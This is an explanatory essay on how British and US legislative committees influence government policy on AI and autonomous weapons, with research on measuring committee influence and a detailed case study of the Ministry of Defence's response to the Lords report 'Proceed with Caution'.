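# How legislative committees influence government AI policy without the power to direct it

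## What a committee can and cannot make a government do

A legislative committee is a small group of lawmakers that a parliament or congress appoints to study a subject, oversee a government department or work on a draft law. Legislatures rely on committees because several hundred members cannot together read a procurement contract or question a general at length. Over the past decade, committees in London, Washington and some European capitals have taken up artificial intelligence (AI). Their subjects include weapons that choose their own targets and the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier AI.

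No legislative committee can order a defence ministry to cancel a weapon, or even to adopt a particular definition of one. Formal authority is the legal power to bind the executive, meaning the ministers, departments and armed forces that carry out policy. Legislatures have a good deal of it because they pass laws and approve spending, but a committee acting alone has almost none. Governments still sometimes change policy after a committee presses them. This influence, the part of a committee's effect that no law compels, is much harder to observe than a vote or a statute.

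### The British inquiry

Britain's present system of select committees, which investigate a subject or a department and report on it, dates from 25 June 1979, when the House of Commons voted by 248 to 12 to appoint twelve of them. Each was to examine the spending, administration and policy of a main government department, and the House gave them power to send for people, papers and records. According to Norton, in *Departmental Select Committees*, members of parliament (MPs) had spent the 1970s growing readier to vote against their own leaders and wanted more say over policy. The committees' inability to coerce anyone was part of their appeal, because members without a ministerial post could do constructive work on them without breaking with their party.

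An earlier experiment had shown MPs how much committees depended on the government's goodwill. In the late 1960s a Commons committee on agriculture tried to examine the ministry's study of how joining the European Communities would affect farming, but the Foreign Office opposed it. The committee lasted two years, and the government replied to none of its reports.

A departmental committee has up to 11 members, and the parties hold places on it roughly in proportion to their seats in the House. Ministers do not sit on these committees. Since 2010 MPs have elected most of the chairs in a secret ballot of the whole House, which took the choice away from party managers. The governing party still has a majority on a typical committee, so a critical report usually needs support from some of the government's own MPs. The House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, organises its committees by subject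 instead of by department. Alongside its permanent committees it sets up special inquiry committees, which look into one current issue and finish within a year.

Inquiries have no formal template, as the Institute for Government, a London think tank, points out, but most follow the same steps. Members choose a subject and publish terms of reference, a short statement of what they want to find out. They call for written evidence, which comes from academics, companies, lobby groups and private individuals. Members then question witnesses at public hearings, often starting with experts and ending with the responsible minister. The committee can hire outside specialists by the day to help with technical matters. Staff draft a report, members amend and agree it, and the committee publishes it with recommendations to the government.

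The government has undertaken to reply to committee reports within two months where possible, according to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*. It has no statutory duty to do so, and ministers can ask the committee for more time. The committee may publish the reply with its own comments or take further evidence. Some reports are also debated in the chamber. In the Commons, the Liaison Committee, which consists of the committee chairs, selects reports for debate. A minister has to answer in the debate, but the debate places no new legal obligation on the government.

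A department risks little if it handles committee recommendations carelessly. In *The effectiveness and influence of the select committee system* (2019), the House of Commons Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, promised to refer departments whose replies were persistently late or poor to the Leader of the House, who is a member of the government. It also asked every department for a yearly memorandum on its progress in carrying out recommendations, which would let committees compare what a department promised with what it later did.

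The Lords committee on AI in weapons, a special inquiry committee that reported in December 2023, left a typical set of documents. The House of Lords' *AI in Weapon Systems Committee* page lists the inquiry, the report (*Proceed with Caution*), the government's response and a letter to the chair, Lord Lisvane, from James Cartlidge, then the minister for defence procurement. The committee closed when its work ended, so checking what the ministry did next fell to other people.

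### Committees in the US Congress

American committees are in a stronger position than British select committees. The standing committees of the House and Senate draft legislation as well as investigate, and the majority party in each chamber holds the chairs. Select committees do not write the British government's bills, because government departments draft nearly all of them and separate temporary committees review the text line by line.

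Defence is the clearest example. Each year the armed services committees of the House and Senate write the first drafts of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law that sets US defence policy. On 10 June 2026 the Senate committee finished a draft that would write into law the Pentagon's existing standard for human judgment over autonomous weapons (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). The draft binds nobody until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each chamber override a veto.

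American committees can also issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over documents. The British power to send for people and papers looks similar, but in 2019 the Liaison Committee could not agree on how it should be enforced. Enforcement is uncertain in both countries.

Congress has strengthened its committees further by passing some laws that require the executive to report to them. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists three such duties on autonomous weapons. The Secretary of Defense must tell the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the department's policy and explain the reasons. The department must report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It must also notify Congress when an official waives the policy's requirements. British ministers have no comparable statutory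 duty to report to select committees on these weapons.

The two countries differ in the same way over appointments. A Commons committee can question candidates for certain public posts and publish a view on their suitability, which the minister can disregard. A Senate committee questions the president's nominee, and the full Senate then votes on whether to confirm them.

US committees therefore come closer to formal authority than British ones, though only Congress as a whole can take the binding step. An individual member of Congress has much less power. In June 2026 Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth more than half a dozen questions about the Pentagon's plan to revise its autonomous weapons policy. The letter was dated 12 June and asked for answers by 26 June, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous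 weapons policy* (2026). Acting alone, Gallego had no legal means of enforcing that deadline.

### Autonomous weapons and human control

Gallego asked about Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's internal rule on autonomy in weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive's most recent revision before 2026, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets after activation without further action by an operator. A missile that steers itself towards a target picked by a pilot is only semi-autonomous, however sophisticated its guidance. A weapon is also semi-autonomous if the operator picks a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not if the operator picks only a type of tank. A drone launched to find and destroy any tank of a given model is therefore autonomous.

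As shorthand for these differences, officials often say a human is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, "on the loop" if a person can watch and stop a weapon that selects its own targets, and "out of the loop" if the weapon needs no human involvement after activation. Other governments do not have to accept the American categories, and no international definition exists. The wording is also disputed within the United States, where *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating it.

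Human control is contested because the feature that makes these weapons useful to militaries also makes them dangerous. A weapon that needs no operator can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link, but no person reviews each attack before it happens. The US government argued in 2018 that automated identification of targets could make strikes more accurate and spare civilians. Opponents doubt that such weapons can comply with the law of war, which requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians and to weigh civilian harm against military gain. They also ask who would answer for a mistake. The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations that want a pre-emptive ban. Support for regulation is wider. At United Nations talks in Geneva in March 2026, more than 70 states backed a binding standard of human control or judgment, according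 to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*.

The American standard requires less than many people assume. Weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. A commander can meet that test by assessing the area and deciding to launch a weapon that then operates by itself, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explained in a note on the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and its meaning can vary with the weapon and the setting. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025), a former Pentagon official, complained that officials and think tanks keep citing a rule that requires a human in the loop, although no such rule exists.

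The 2023 directive does require a review of most autonomous weapons. Before formal development can begin, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, as must the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. A similar panel must approve it again before troops receive it. Some systems are exempt, including supervised defences that shoot down missiles aimed at a base or a ship. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

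All of this is the department's own rule, which officials issued in 2012 and revised in 2023 without needing a vote in Congress. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) had already interpreted a January Pentagon memorandum as apparently dropping the human-judgment requirement. That reading probably went too far, since the Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement as policy later in March. But it was reasonable to worry, because officials can remove a standard they wrote themselves.

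Britain's Ministry of Defence, which the Commons Defence Committee scrutinises, also sets its own standard. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, quotes the British position as meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". Like the American wording, this lets the ministry judge how much human involvement each situation requires.

Civilian AI falls to a different part of the British government, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which includes the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ministers founded the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a user carry out a cyberattack, and they can do so because the companies cooperate voluntarily. A committee cannot order AISI to test a particular model, and even if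 AISI agrees to, the company can refuse to supply it.

### Four links from a committee to a change in practice

For a committee to change what any of these bodies does, four things have to happen in order: the committee acts, officials pay attention, a decision changes and practice changes. Suppose a committee publishes a report recommending a new rule on testing autonomous drones. Officials then have to take the recommendation seriously enough to put it before someone who can decide, and that person has to adopt the rule. The people who buy and operate drones then have to follow it.

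A committee's influence can fail at any of these steps. Members may not agree on a report, or may run out of time before an election. Officials may ignore a report, as when the government left the agriculture committee's reports unanswered in the 1960s. The government's undertaking to reply within two months makes such silence less likely, but a department can still study a report closely and reject every recommendation in it.

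A government may say it accepts a recommendation (take-up) without making the recommended change (implementation), and this failure is the easiest to miss. A department may let an accepted proposal lapse or lack the staff to carry it out. Liang notes that the administration's 2026 budget request would have cut two-thirds of the funding for the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing of weapons. A new testing rule achieves little if too few people remain to check the tests.

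A committee can also influence a government before it publishes anything. The Institute for Government found that an inquiry can have an effect through its process as well as its report, for example when a hearing forces a department to work out its position. Officials may also change a decision because they expect a committee to examine it, which political scientists call an anticipated reaction. The idea is an old one in Whitehall. According to Norton, the Haldane Committee, which reviewed the organisation of British government in 1918, worried that civil servants spent too much effort anticipating criticism from a poorly informed Parliament. It hoped that well-informed committees would free them for more constructive work.

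A changed decision does not prove that a committee caused the change. On 5 June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would instruct the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons. Trump signed an order to rewrite that policy, Directive 3000.09, on the same day, so the Pentagon had to start work whether or not the committee's draft became law.

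## How researchers measure a committee's influence

Researchers can rarely tell from one case whether a committee caused a change, because other people are usually pressing for the same thing, as the president was when the House committee took up the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. They have therefore looked for patterns across many cases. British scholars have mostly counted committees' recommendations and checked what the government did with them. In the United States, the legal scholar Brian Feinstein tracked thousands of federal agency failures to see whether they recurred after a committee hearing.

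### Counting what the government accepts

*Selective Influence* (2011), by Meg Russell and Meghan Benton of the Constitution Unit at University College London, is the main British study. Russell and Benton studied seven Commons select committees from 1997 to 2010 and carried out more than 50 interviews with people in Parliament and government. The Nuffield Foundation funded the project. Commons committee staff collaborated on it, which gave the researchers good access but also meant that some of their partners had a stake in the findings.

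The researchers estimated that select committees published almost 1,500 inquiry reports over those years, containing almost 40,000 conclusions and recommendations. About 19,000 of these were requests to central government. That was too many to judge by impression, so they coded the requests, sorting the text into fixed categories that could be counted.

Caygill later adapted the same coding scheme in *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament* and described its steps. The researcher first notes whom a recommendation addresses and sets aside any that central government could not act on. The researcher then records the type of action the recommendation calls for, such as publishing information, issuing guidance, commissioning research, spending money, altering a procedure or changing the law. Next, the researcher grades the size of the change, which Russell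 and Benton classed as none or small, medium, or large. Finally, the researcher finds the passage in the government response that answers the recommendation and places it on a five-step scale from outright rejection to outright acceptance.

A committee might recommend that the Ministry of Defence publish its definition of an autonomous weapon and put that definition into law. The ministry might do the first and refuse the second. Caygill split such recommendations into separate requests so that each could have its own answer.

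Russell and Benton found that the government formally accepted about 40% of the recommendations directed at it. Implementation was harder to check because some recommendations were too vague to assess. The government carried out about 44% of the recommendations whose implementation the researchers could measure.

Take-up and implementation percentages have different bases, and the recommendations a government accepts need not be the ones it carries out. Governments let some accepted proposals lapse, and they sometimes adopt one they had rejected. If a government accepted 40 of 100 recommendations, carried out 25 of those and later adopted 15 of the 60 it had rejected, take-up and implementation would both be 40%, but the outcome would differ from the government's reply for 30 of the 100.

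The average also combines very different requests. According to the Nuffield Foundation, around 40% of the recommendations asked for a small policy change or for the government to continue what it was already doing. These succeeded more often than the rest, but about a third of the recommendations for significant change also succeeded, which suggests that committees can win more than trivial concessions. Only about a fifth of all recommendations concerned the government's flagship policies, so the overall figures mostly describe less prominent parts of its work.

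An earlier study by Derek Hawes, published in 1993, put the acceptance rate for committee recommendations on environmental policy at 60%. Hawes combined government responses with case studies and interviews, and warned that a committee's influence could be indirect, hard to see and slow to take effect. The two studies covered different committees and different governments, and any committee can raise its acceptance rate by asking for less, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show that environmental committees were 50% more persuasive than the others or that committees weakened after the early 1990s.

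Other researchers have looked beyond the government's first response. Hindmoor, Larkin and Kennon (2009) checked whether recommendations from the Commons Education Committee later appeared in legislation. They also interviewed politicians and civil servants, and looked for effects on Parliament, the media and the political parties. They found individual cases of influence but had trouble finding a pattern. Checking legislation could not detect changes that needed no new law, and these make up much of what a department does.

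Caygill studied post-legislative scrutiny, in which a committee looks back at an Act to see whether it has worked. The study covered all 20 full inquiries of this kind by Commons and Lords committees between 2005 and 2017, which made 504 requests to central government. Caygill expanded the old three-step scale for the size of a request to six steps, because requests for more money and requests to amend an Act had both counted as "medium". Caygill then used a statistical model to estimate how the size and type of a request, and features of the committee and the original law, affected the government's answer. The government was more likely to reject requests for stronger action, and committees generally asked for weaker action.

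The committees' choice of subjects was also lopsided. Seventeen of the 20 Acts dated from the Labour governments of 1997 to 2010. By the time of the study, departments should have reviewed 70 Acts from the first two parliamentary sessions of the coalition government that followed, but committees had taken up only two of them. Caygill raised the possibility that the party in power affected the choice. An acceptance rate covers only the questions a committee chose to ask, and committees may avoid those that would most embarrass the current government.

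### Influence that leaves no recommendation behind

Russell and Benton thought their percentages missed some of a committee's influence. They identified seven other kinds, several of which work through people outside the department that has to reply.

A committee can contribute to wider debate, such as when MPs or journalists take up its arguments during the passage of a bill. Russell studied this further with Daniel Gover in research on 12 government bills. In the chapter *The Role of Select Committees*, they found that Commons and Lords select committees had extensive influence. The committees informed members, shaped debates and encouraged amendments, and sometimes helped the government as well. But a mention in debate is a loose measure of influence. Caygill cites a 2009 study by Tolley, who counted references in both chambers to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. Tolley found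 that ministers had mostly not considered the committee's views while drafting their bills, and that the committee could not stop those bills from passing.

Committees also bring evidence together. The LSE GV314 Group estimates in *UK parliamentary select committees* that Commons select committees hear two to three thousand witnesses in a calendar year and receive roughly four times as many written submissions. A third of the written submissions in the group's survey took more than two days to write. A civil servant working on a new subject can find in one report a collection of expert opinion that the department never assembled. An inquiry may also draw attention to a neglected issue and move it up a minister's list of priorities.

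Russell and Benton used the term "brokering" for a less familiar effect, in which a committee improves transparency within or between departments. An AI inquiry might, for example, take evidence from both the defence ministry and the technology department, and officials in each could learn from the transcript what the other was planning. Accountability is the more traditional function, and means that ministers have to explain and defend what they did, whether or not they then do anything differently. Exposure means bringing a failure to public attention. Russell and Benton thought embarrassment was a key form of influence, but warned that committees chasing headlines can drift into "ambulance chasing".

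The last of the seven is "generating fear", in which officials change policy because they expect a committee to react. Suppose a team in the Ministry of Defence wants to buy a drone that selects its own targets, but there is no written rule on who may authorise its use. While the team is preparing the paper for ministers, an official points out that the Defence Committee is bound to ask about this, so the team writes a rule. At the hearing a member does ask and gets a sensible answer. The committee makes no recommendation about authorisation because the rule already exists, so a researcher working from published reports would record no influence.

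Finding such a case means talking to the official or comparing successive drafts of the paper, and outsiders can seldom do either. Even the official may not be sure whether the committee mattered more than the ministry's lawyers. Fear can also push people towards the option that is easiest to defend in public, which may not be the best one. The LSE GV314 Group regards this kind of effect as hard to assess but impossible to dismiss, which seems fair.

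To study committees' influence more closely, the Institute for Government held more than 40 interviews, including with people from both sides of inquiries, for its report *Select committees under scrutiny*. It examined three bodies from the 2010–15 parliament: the Defence and Home Affairs select committees and the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a temporary body of MPs and peers. The institute identified six sources of committee influence. It advised committees to put more effort into the "softer" ones, such as expertise and good relationships, and to be slower to invoke their formal status and powers.

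This fits what a government official told Russell and Gover, that ministers listened to select committees because they were "a bunch of serious people who think about these things". If that is right, a committee that seems more interested in performing for the cameras should lose influence. To see whether committees grandstand, the LSE GV314 Group surveyed 919 people who had given evidence, 733 to Commons committees and 186 to Lords committees, including witnesses to the Lords inquiry that produced *AI in the UK*. The group found some signs of grandstanding, but not enough to undermine the committees' evidence gathering.

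That survey left out ministers and civil servants, partly because civil service guidance forbids officials from answering such questionnaires. Witnesses can judge whether a committee listened to them, but they cannot know whether a department then listened to the committee. Researchers mainly get round this with interviews, but interviewees have reasons to slant their answers. The Institute for Government observed that departments gain little from research that credits Parliament with their improvements. It also found that select committees showed remarkably little interest in feedback on their own work.

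### Comparing agency failures with and without a hearing

Counting recommendations also can't show what the government would have done if the committee had never met. Feinstein, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, addressed this problem with American data in *Congress in the Administrative State* (2018).

Feinstein begins with a case from 2000, when Americans learned that failures of Firestone tyres had caused more than a hundred deaths. Congress passed a law that gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration until mid-2002 to set up a system for collecting accident data from manufacturers, but the agency was slow to act. In 2002 members of a House subcommittee sharply criticised its administrator at a hearing. Nine months later the first phase of the system was ready, and the agency then ordered a recall based on the data.

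The sequence suggests that the hearing worked, but Feinstein says one would need to compare it with a similar problem on which Congress held no hearing. So Feinstein compiled 14,431 agency "infractions", actions or failures that a committee might plausibly have investigated. They came from reports by inspectors general, who are watchdogs inside the agencies, from annual lists of agencies' main management challenges, and from editorials in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*, according to *Feinstein on Congressional Oversight of the Executive Branch*, a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog. For each infraction, Feinstein recorded whether Congress held a hearing on it within a year and whether it reappeared in the data the following year.

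Infractions that led to a hearing were 18.5% less likely to recur than otherwise similar ones that did not. Agencies committed an average of 656 infractions a year, and 239 of them continued or recurred. Feinstein estimates that hearings prevented another 47 from doing so, or roughly one in six of the about 286 that would have recurred without hearings. The effect is useful but modest, given that the House typically held 221 critical hearings a year and the Senate 82.

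Committees choose what to investigate, so the drop may reflect other differences between the two groups rather than the hearings. Feinstein argues that if a committee is friendlier to an industry than most members of Congress are, it may prefer not to draw attention to lax enforcement, because Congress might respond with a stricter law than the committee wants. Hearings are therefore most likely when the committee, the chamber and the agency hold views that make a threat of new legislation believable. An agency facing such a threat may have reason to reform before anyone calls a hearing.

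Public outrage could also make hearings look more effective than they are. A scandal can both prompt a hearing and frighten an agency into fixing the problem, and a researcher would then credit the hearing with the scandal's effect as well as its own. Other biases would make hearings look less effective than they are. If committees pick the hardest problems, the cases with hearings were already less likely to be fixed. Agencies that have had no hearing may also behave better because they have watched another agency go through one, which would shrink the measured difference between the groups.

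The measure of success is flawed because an infraction counts as recurring if a watchdog or newspaper reports it again, so a problem can disappear from the data when newspapers stop covering it. A year is also a short time for many government programmes, and an agency might avoid an infraction for twelve months and then repeat it. Improper payments, which are payments an agency should not have made or made in the wrong amount, would be a more consistent measure because they are recorded as sums of money. But they would measure waste and show little about whether a committee had changed a policy.

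The 18.5% figure may also not apply to Britain. Feinstein argues that hearings have influence because Congress might legislate afterwards. A British minister whose party has a majority in the Commons has much less reason to fear a law the government does not want.

### Three ways to misjudge a committee

The easiest mistake is to credit a committee with something the government already planned to do. A department already writing an AI policy will gladly accept a recommendation to write one, and many recommendations ask the government only to continue an existing policy. A published timetable or an earlier budget line can show that the work had already started. A minister's assurance that the change was coming anyway is much weaker evidence, because ministers like to take credit for ideas. Even when a plan was already under way, a committee may have sped it up or made it awkward to abandon.

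Acceptance rates can also mislead because some requests are easier to accept than others. Russell and Benton found that governments were more willing to accept calls for disclosure and guidance, and noted that a committee could make itself look influential by asking for weak things. Comparing two committees by acceptance rate could therefore rank the more timid one higher. A committee that wins three of ten major requests has probably changed more than one that wins eight of ten minor ones, though its score is less than half as high. The problem is worse when there are few requests to count. The Lords committee on AI in weapons reached 36 conclusions, and each would move its score by almost three percentage points, however significant it was.

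Researchers can also underestimate a committee's influence by missing changes made before its report. Departments know when an inquiry is under way and roughly what it will criticise, and they have good reason to announce improvements shortly before publication. The government response can then describe the recommended policy as already in place, which looks the same on paper as a plan that predated the committee's interest. A researcher can sometimes distinguish the two by comparing the date of the decision with the launch of the inquiry, or with the first critical letter from its chair, instead of with the report. This method still misses cases where officials acted before there was any inquiry because they expected one.

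### Questions to ask of any claim

Anyone who claims that a committee changed policy should be able to answer the questions below. Several are hard to answer even for the tyre hearing, which is a fairly strong case.

- What changed in practice? A promise in a government response is only take-up. The American agency did build its system and did use it for a recall, so the hearing passes easily here.

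- Had the change begun before the committee showed an interest? Congress had already ordered the system and set a deadline. The hearing can explain why the agency sped up, but the idea came from the earlier law.

- How much did the committee ask for, and how much of that did it get? The subcommittee wanted an agency to obey an existing law, which is a smaller request than asking it to adopt a policy it dislikes.

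- Who else was pushing? In this case there was a statute, and a public that had seen months of television news about the tyres. The Transportation Department also reviewed the agency's defect investigations that year. Any of these might have been enough.

- How did the committee's pressure reach the person who made the decision? Good evidence would be a draft that changed after a hearing, or the recollection of an official with nothing to gain. Politicians' own accounts are worth less. Fred Upton, the law's main sponsor in the House, took part in the hearing and announced the recall in a press release two years later, which Feinstein classes as credit-claiming.

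- What happened where no committee acted? Feinstein needed more than 14,000 cases to attempt an answer. For a single British report on autonomous weapons, the best available comparison may be an allied government that faced the same choice without an inquiry, or another part of the ministry's AI policy that the committee left alone.

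## Reports that require a written reply

The government response is the easiest place to start looking for a British committee's influence because it records the department's position. Officials go through the report, decide what the minister can accept and draft answers that other departments will agree to. They must reply in writing even when they reject a recommendation, and the reply stays on the public record after they have changed jobs.

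Members can then quote the reply back to the government. If a minister has written that a document will appear "shortly", an MP can ask a year later where it is. A promise to "explore options" is much harder to break, because a department can say years later that it is still exploring them.

The Lords committee on AI in weapons received both kinds of answer. Its report, *Proceed with Caution*, came out on 1 December 2023, after the committee had taken evidence for most of a year. The Ministry of Defence had called its 2022 policy on AI "Ambitious, Safe, Responsible". The committee wrote in *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), UK Parliament's summary for the public, that this aspiration had not lived up to reality. The summary put four proposals first. The committee said Britain should lead efforts to reach an international agreement on autonomous weapons and to ban AI from the systems that control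 nuclear weapons. It also said the ministry should define autonomous weapons and keep humans in control of them from design to deployment.

The Ministry of Defence replied on 21 February 2024, about three weeks after its two-month deadline. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) reprints all 36 of the committee's numbered points and answers them in groups.

### Sorting the 36 points

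Twelve of the 36 are conclusions, which ask for nothing. Conclusion 23, for instance, holds that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The other 24 are recommendations, and the ministry's answers to them fall into four groups:

- **Newly accepted:** the ministry promised something specific that it was not doing when the inquiry began.
- **Under way:** it agreed, or raised no objection, and pointed to existing policy or work.
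- **Deferred:** it offered only to explore, review or continue discussing what the committee wanted.
- **Refused:** it said no, or answered with a position that rules the request out.

| No. | What the committee asked for | How the ministry answered | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Publish the ethics panel's terms, members, agendas and minutes, and a yearly transparency report | Will publish terms, members and minutes; considering regular reports | Newly accepted |
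| 3 | Apply the Bletchley Declaration, a 2023 international statement on AI safety, to defence | Existing principles already match it | Under way |
| 7 | Put enough resources into high-quality data | Data strategy and sharing with allies already exist | Under way |
| 11 | Build human control into every stage of a system's life | Existing commitment | Under way |
| 12 | Train operators to understand and override weapons | Agrees; plans date from 2022 | Under way |
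| 14 | Fund research and compare weapons with human performance | Research continues, with a focus on humans and machines working together | Under way |
| 15 | Protect British systems against enemy weapons and interference | Significant work in progress | Under way |
| 17 | Defend citizens against non-state groups' autonomous weapons | A Home Office unit handles hostile drones | Under way |
| 18 | Avoid uses that could escalate a conflict | Research and international work in progress | Under way |
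| 21 | Show that weapons will have enough human control to be lawful | Existing controls ensure this | Under way |
| 24 | Commit to meaningful human control | Already committed | Under way |
| 26 | Explain how the ethical principles will apply in Britain | Entirely agrees; a rulebook is coming | Under way |
| 27 | Set out plans to lead on responsible standards | Same answer as 26 | Under way |
| 31 | Fix the shortage of skilled staff | Steps from the 2022 strategy | Under way |
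| 33 | Widen the ethics panel's remit to armed conflict and autonomous weapons | Already within its remit | Under way |
| 34 | Give Parliament time and information for scrutiny | Already committed | Under way |
| 2 | Publish yearly spending on AI | Exploring "medium-term solutions" | Deferred |
| 9 | Develop testing standards for autonomous weapons | Will review testing policies and update them if necessary | Deferred |
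| 22 | Show that legal reviews can cope with weapons that keep learning | Reviews will need to adapt; no thresholds given | Deferred |
| 25 | Agree an international instrument swiftly | Existing law works; talks should continue at the United Nations | Deferred |
| 29 | Set up an independent committee to overhaul AI procurement | Will examine options, possibly including such a body | Deferred |
| 5 | Adopt definitions of autonomous weapons | Does not agree | Refused |
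| 19 | Lead efforts to ban AI in nuclear command | Restates a weaker commitment | Refused |
| 35 | Engage with the public | Consulting the public is not usual in defence | Refused |

Of the 24 recommendations, one was newly accepted, 15 were under way, five were deferred and three were refused. If each conclusion is grouped with the recommendation it introduces, and the committee's closing welcome for responsible AI is counted as under way, the totals for all 36 conclusions and recommendations are one newly accepted, 23 under way, eight deferred and four refused.

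Some of these classifications are debatable. Recommendation 31 could count as deferred, since the ministry offered no new pay scales, and Recommendation 25 could count as refused. Neither change would raise the number of new acceptances above one.

The ministry accepted 16 of the 24 recommendations, or two-thirds, well above the 40% that Russell and Benton found across seven Commons committees. But it said it was already doing 15 of those 16 things. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that monitors British military drones, concluded in *Proceed in Harmony* that the ministry was describing a course it had already chosen. That seems mostly right. The ministry ended by saying that "proceed with caution" mirrored its own approach, and so presented a critical report as an endorsement.

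### How to decline without saying no

The ministry flatly refused only the definition. Its other evasions take closer reading.

The committee wanted the ministry to publish its annual spending on AI because outsiders could not judge whether the amount was sensible. The ministry replied that AI is usually one part of a larger system, and compared the problem to pricing the AI inside a smartphone. This is a real difficulty, but an agreed estimate with stated assumptions would have been better than nothing. The ministry mentioned plans to make AI a separate category in its purchasing records, but gave no date for publishing a figure.

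The committee asked Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to launch. It worried that leaders under time pressure might mistake an AI tool's statistical guess for a fact. The ministry restated its commitment to keep human political control of nuclear weapons "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems". That commitment would allow uses of AI that the committee's proposed ban would not. For example, AI could be used to interpret radar data and warn of incoming missiles, as long as the prime minister decided how to respond, even with only a few minutes to do so.

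Recommendation 25 called for an effective international instrument that would prohibit weapons incapable of complying with the law of war. Lord Browne, a former defence secretary, had already pressed the minister on this at the September 2023 hearing, pointing out that the United Nations talks in Geneva work by consensus and that Russia had used that rule as an effective veto (AI in Weapons Systems Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). The ministry nevertheless named those talks as the right place to negotiate. It reported that Britain had joined other states in giving the talks a new mandate to draw up elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", wording Britain could support without deciding whether it wanted a treaty.

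Answering in groups also let the ministry leave out parts of a request. The committee had asked for thresholds that would trigger a new legal review when a weapon changed its behaviour after deployment. In a single reply to three numbered points, the ministry wrote that another review "would be appropriate" after a material change. It did not say how much change would be material, and a weapon that learns a little from every mission might never obviously meet that standard.

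Members can press such points again in a debate. The Lords debated the report on 19 April 2024, and Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) records that the Earl of Minto, a defence minister, thanked the committee in his reply for an "informative report".

### The one new concession

Recommendation 32 concerned the ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel, a group of academics, industry specialists and officials that has met since 2021 and has no power to make decisions. At first the public did not know the panel existed. According to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2021), the ministry planned to disclose the panel's existence and membership but had not set a date.

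The ministry conceded the main point before the committee had recommended anything. Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023) recounts how Browne questioned Mariarosaria Taddeo, an Oxford professor who sits on the panel, about its membership at a hearing in spring 2023. In August the ministry was still refusing to publish the panel's terms and minutes. Drone Wars UK obtained papers through a freedom of information request and posted them in its *Military AI* (2023). On 7 September the committee questioned Cartlidge and Paul Lincoln, the ministry's second most senior civil servant, who chaired the panel.

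Eight days later Lincoln told the panel that the ministry wanted to publish the panel's minutes. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) also record Lincoln saying that the meeting was timely, because ministry staff and panel members had given evidence to the Lords and interest in the panel was growing. In November the ministry wrote to tell the committee that it was considering publication, and on 1 December the committee recommended publication.

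The inquiry probably caused this change, though the report did not. The ministry changed its position within weeks of refusing, and its own minutes link the panel's new prominence to the Lords. Independent panel members had also repeatedly asked for openness, and there was less to gain from secrecy once campaigners had published some of the papers. The committee added a hearing at which the panel's chair had to appear in person, followed by a written record of the promise.

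The Ministry of Defence partly kept its promise. It published the panel's terms of reference, membership list and minutes of earlier meetings, and later published further minutes. On its page for the panel, the ministry lists those three kinds of document but does not mention the yearly transparency report that the committee also wanted.

### An open panel that stopped meeting

Publication showed how seldom the panel met. It was originally meant to meet often at first and then quarterly, which would have meant about 20 meetings by the end of 2025. It held its eleventh on 3 December 2025, almost ten months after the tenth. The ministry had not yet confirmed a future chair, so its chief scientific adviser stood in. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that members asked for more frequent meetings and that officials promised a plan for a regular schedule.

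On 13 November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, reported that the panel had not met since. Its story was about the Digital Targeting Web, a network meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces so they can find and strike targets faster. The government announced in 2025 that it would spend more than £1 billion on the network, with delivery due in 2027.

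The panel had discussed this kind of system at the December meeting, where Alexander Blanchard, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, presented work on AI that helps people choose targets but doesn't fire on them itself. Blanchard had also given evidence to the Lords committee in 2023. Blanchard argued that such a system might label a civilian as a fighter, but that harm follows only if a person believes the label and acts on it, so the important safeguard is users' ability to challenge or disregard the system's output. Panel members also warned that checks designed around a machine's needs could slowly displace human judgment. They wanted future doctrine to consider how to track the many small AI-informed decisions that lead to a strike.

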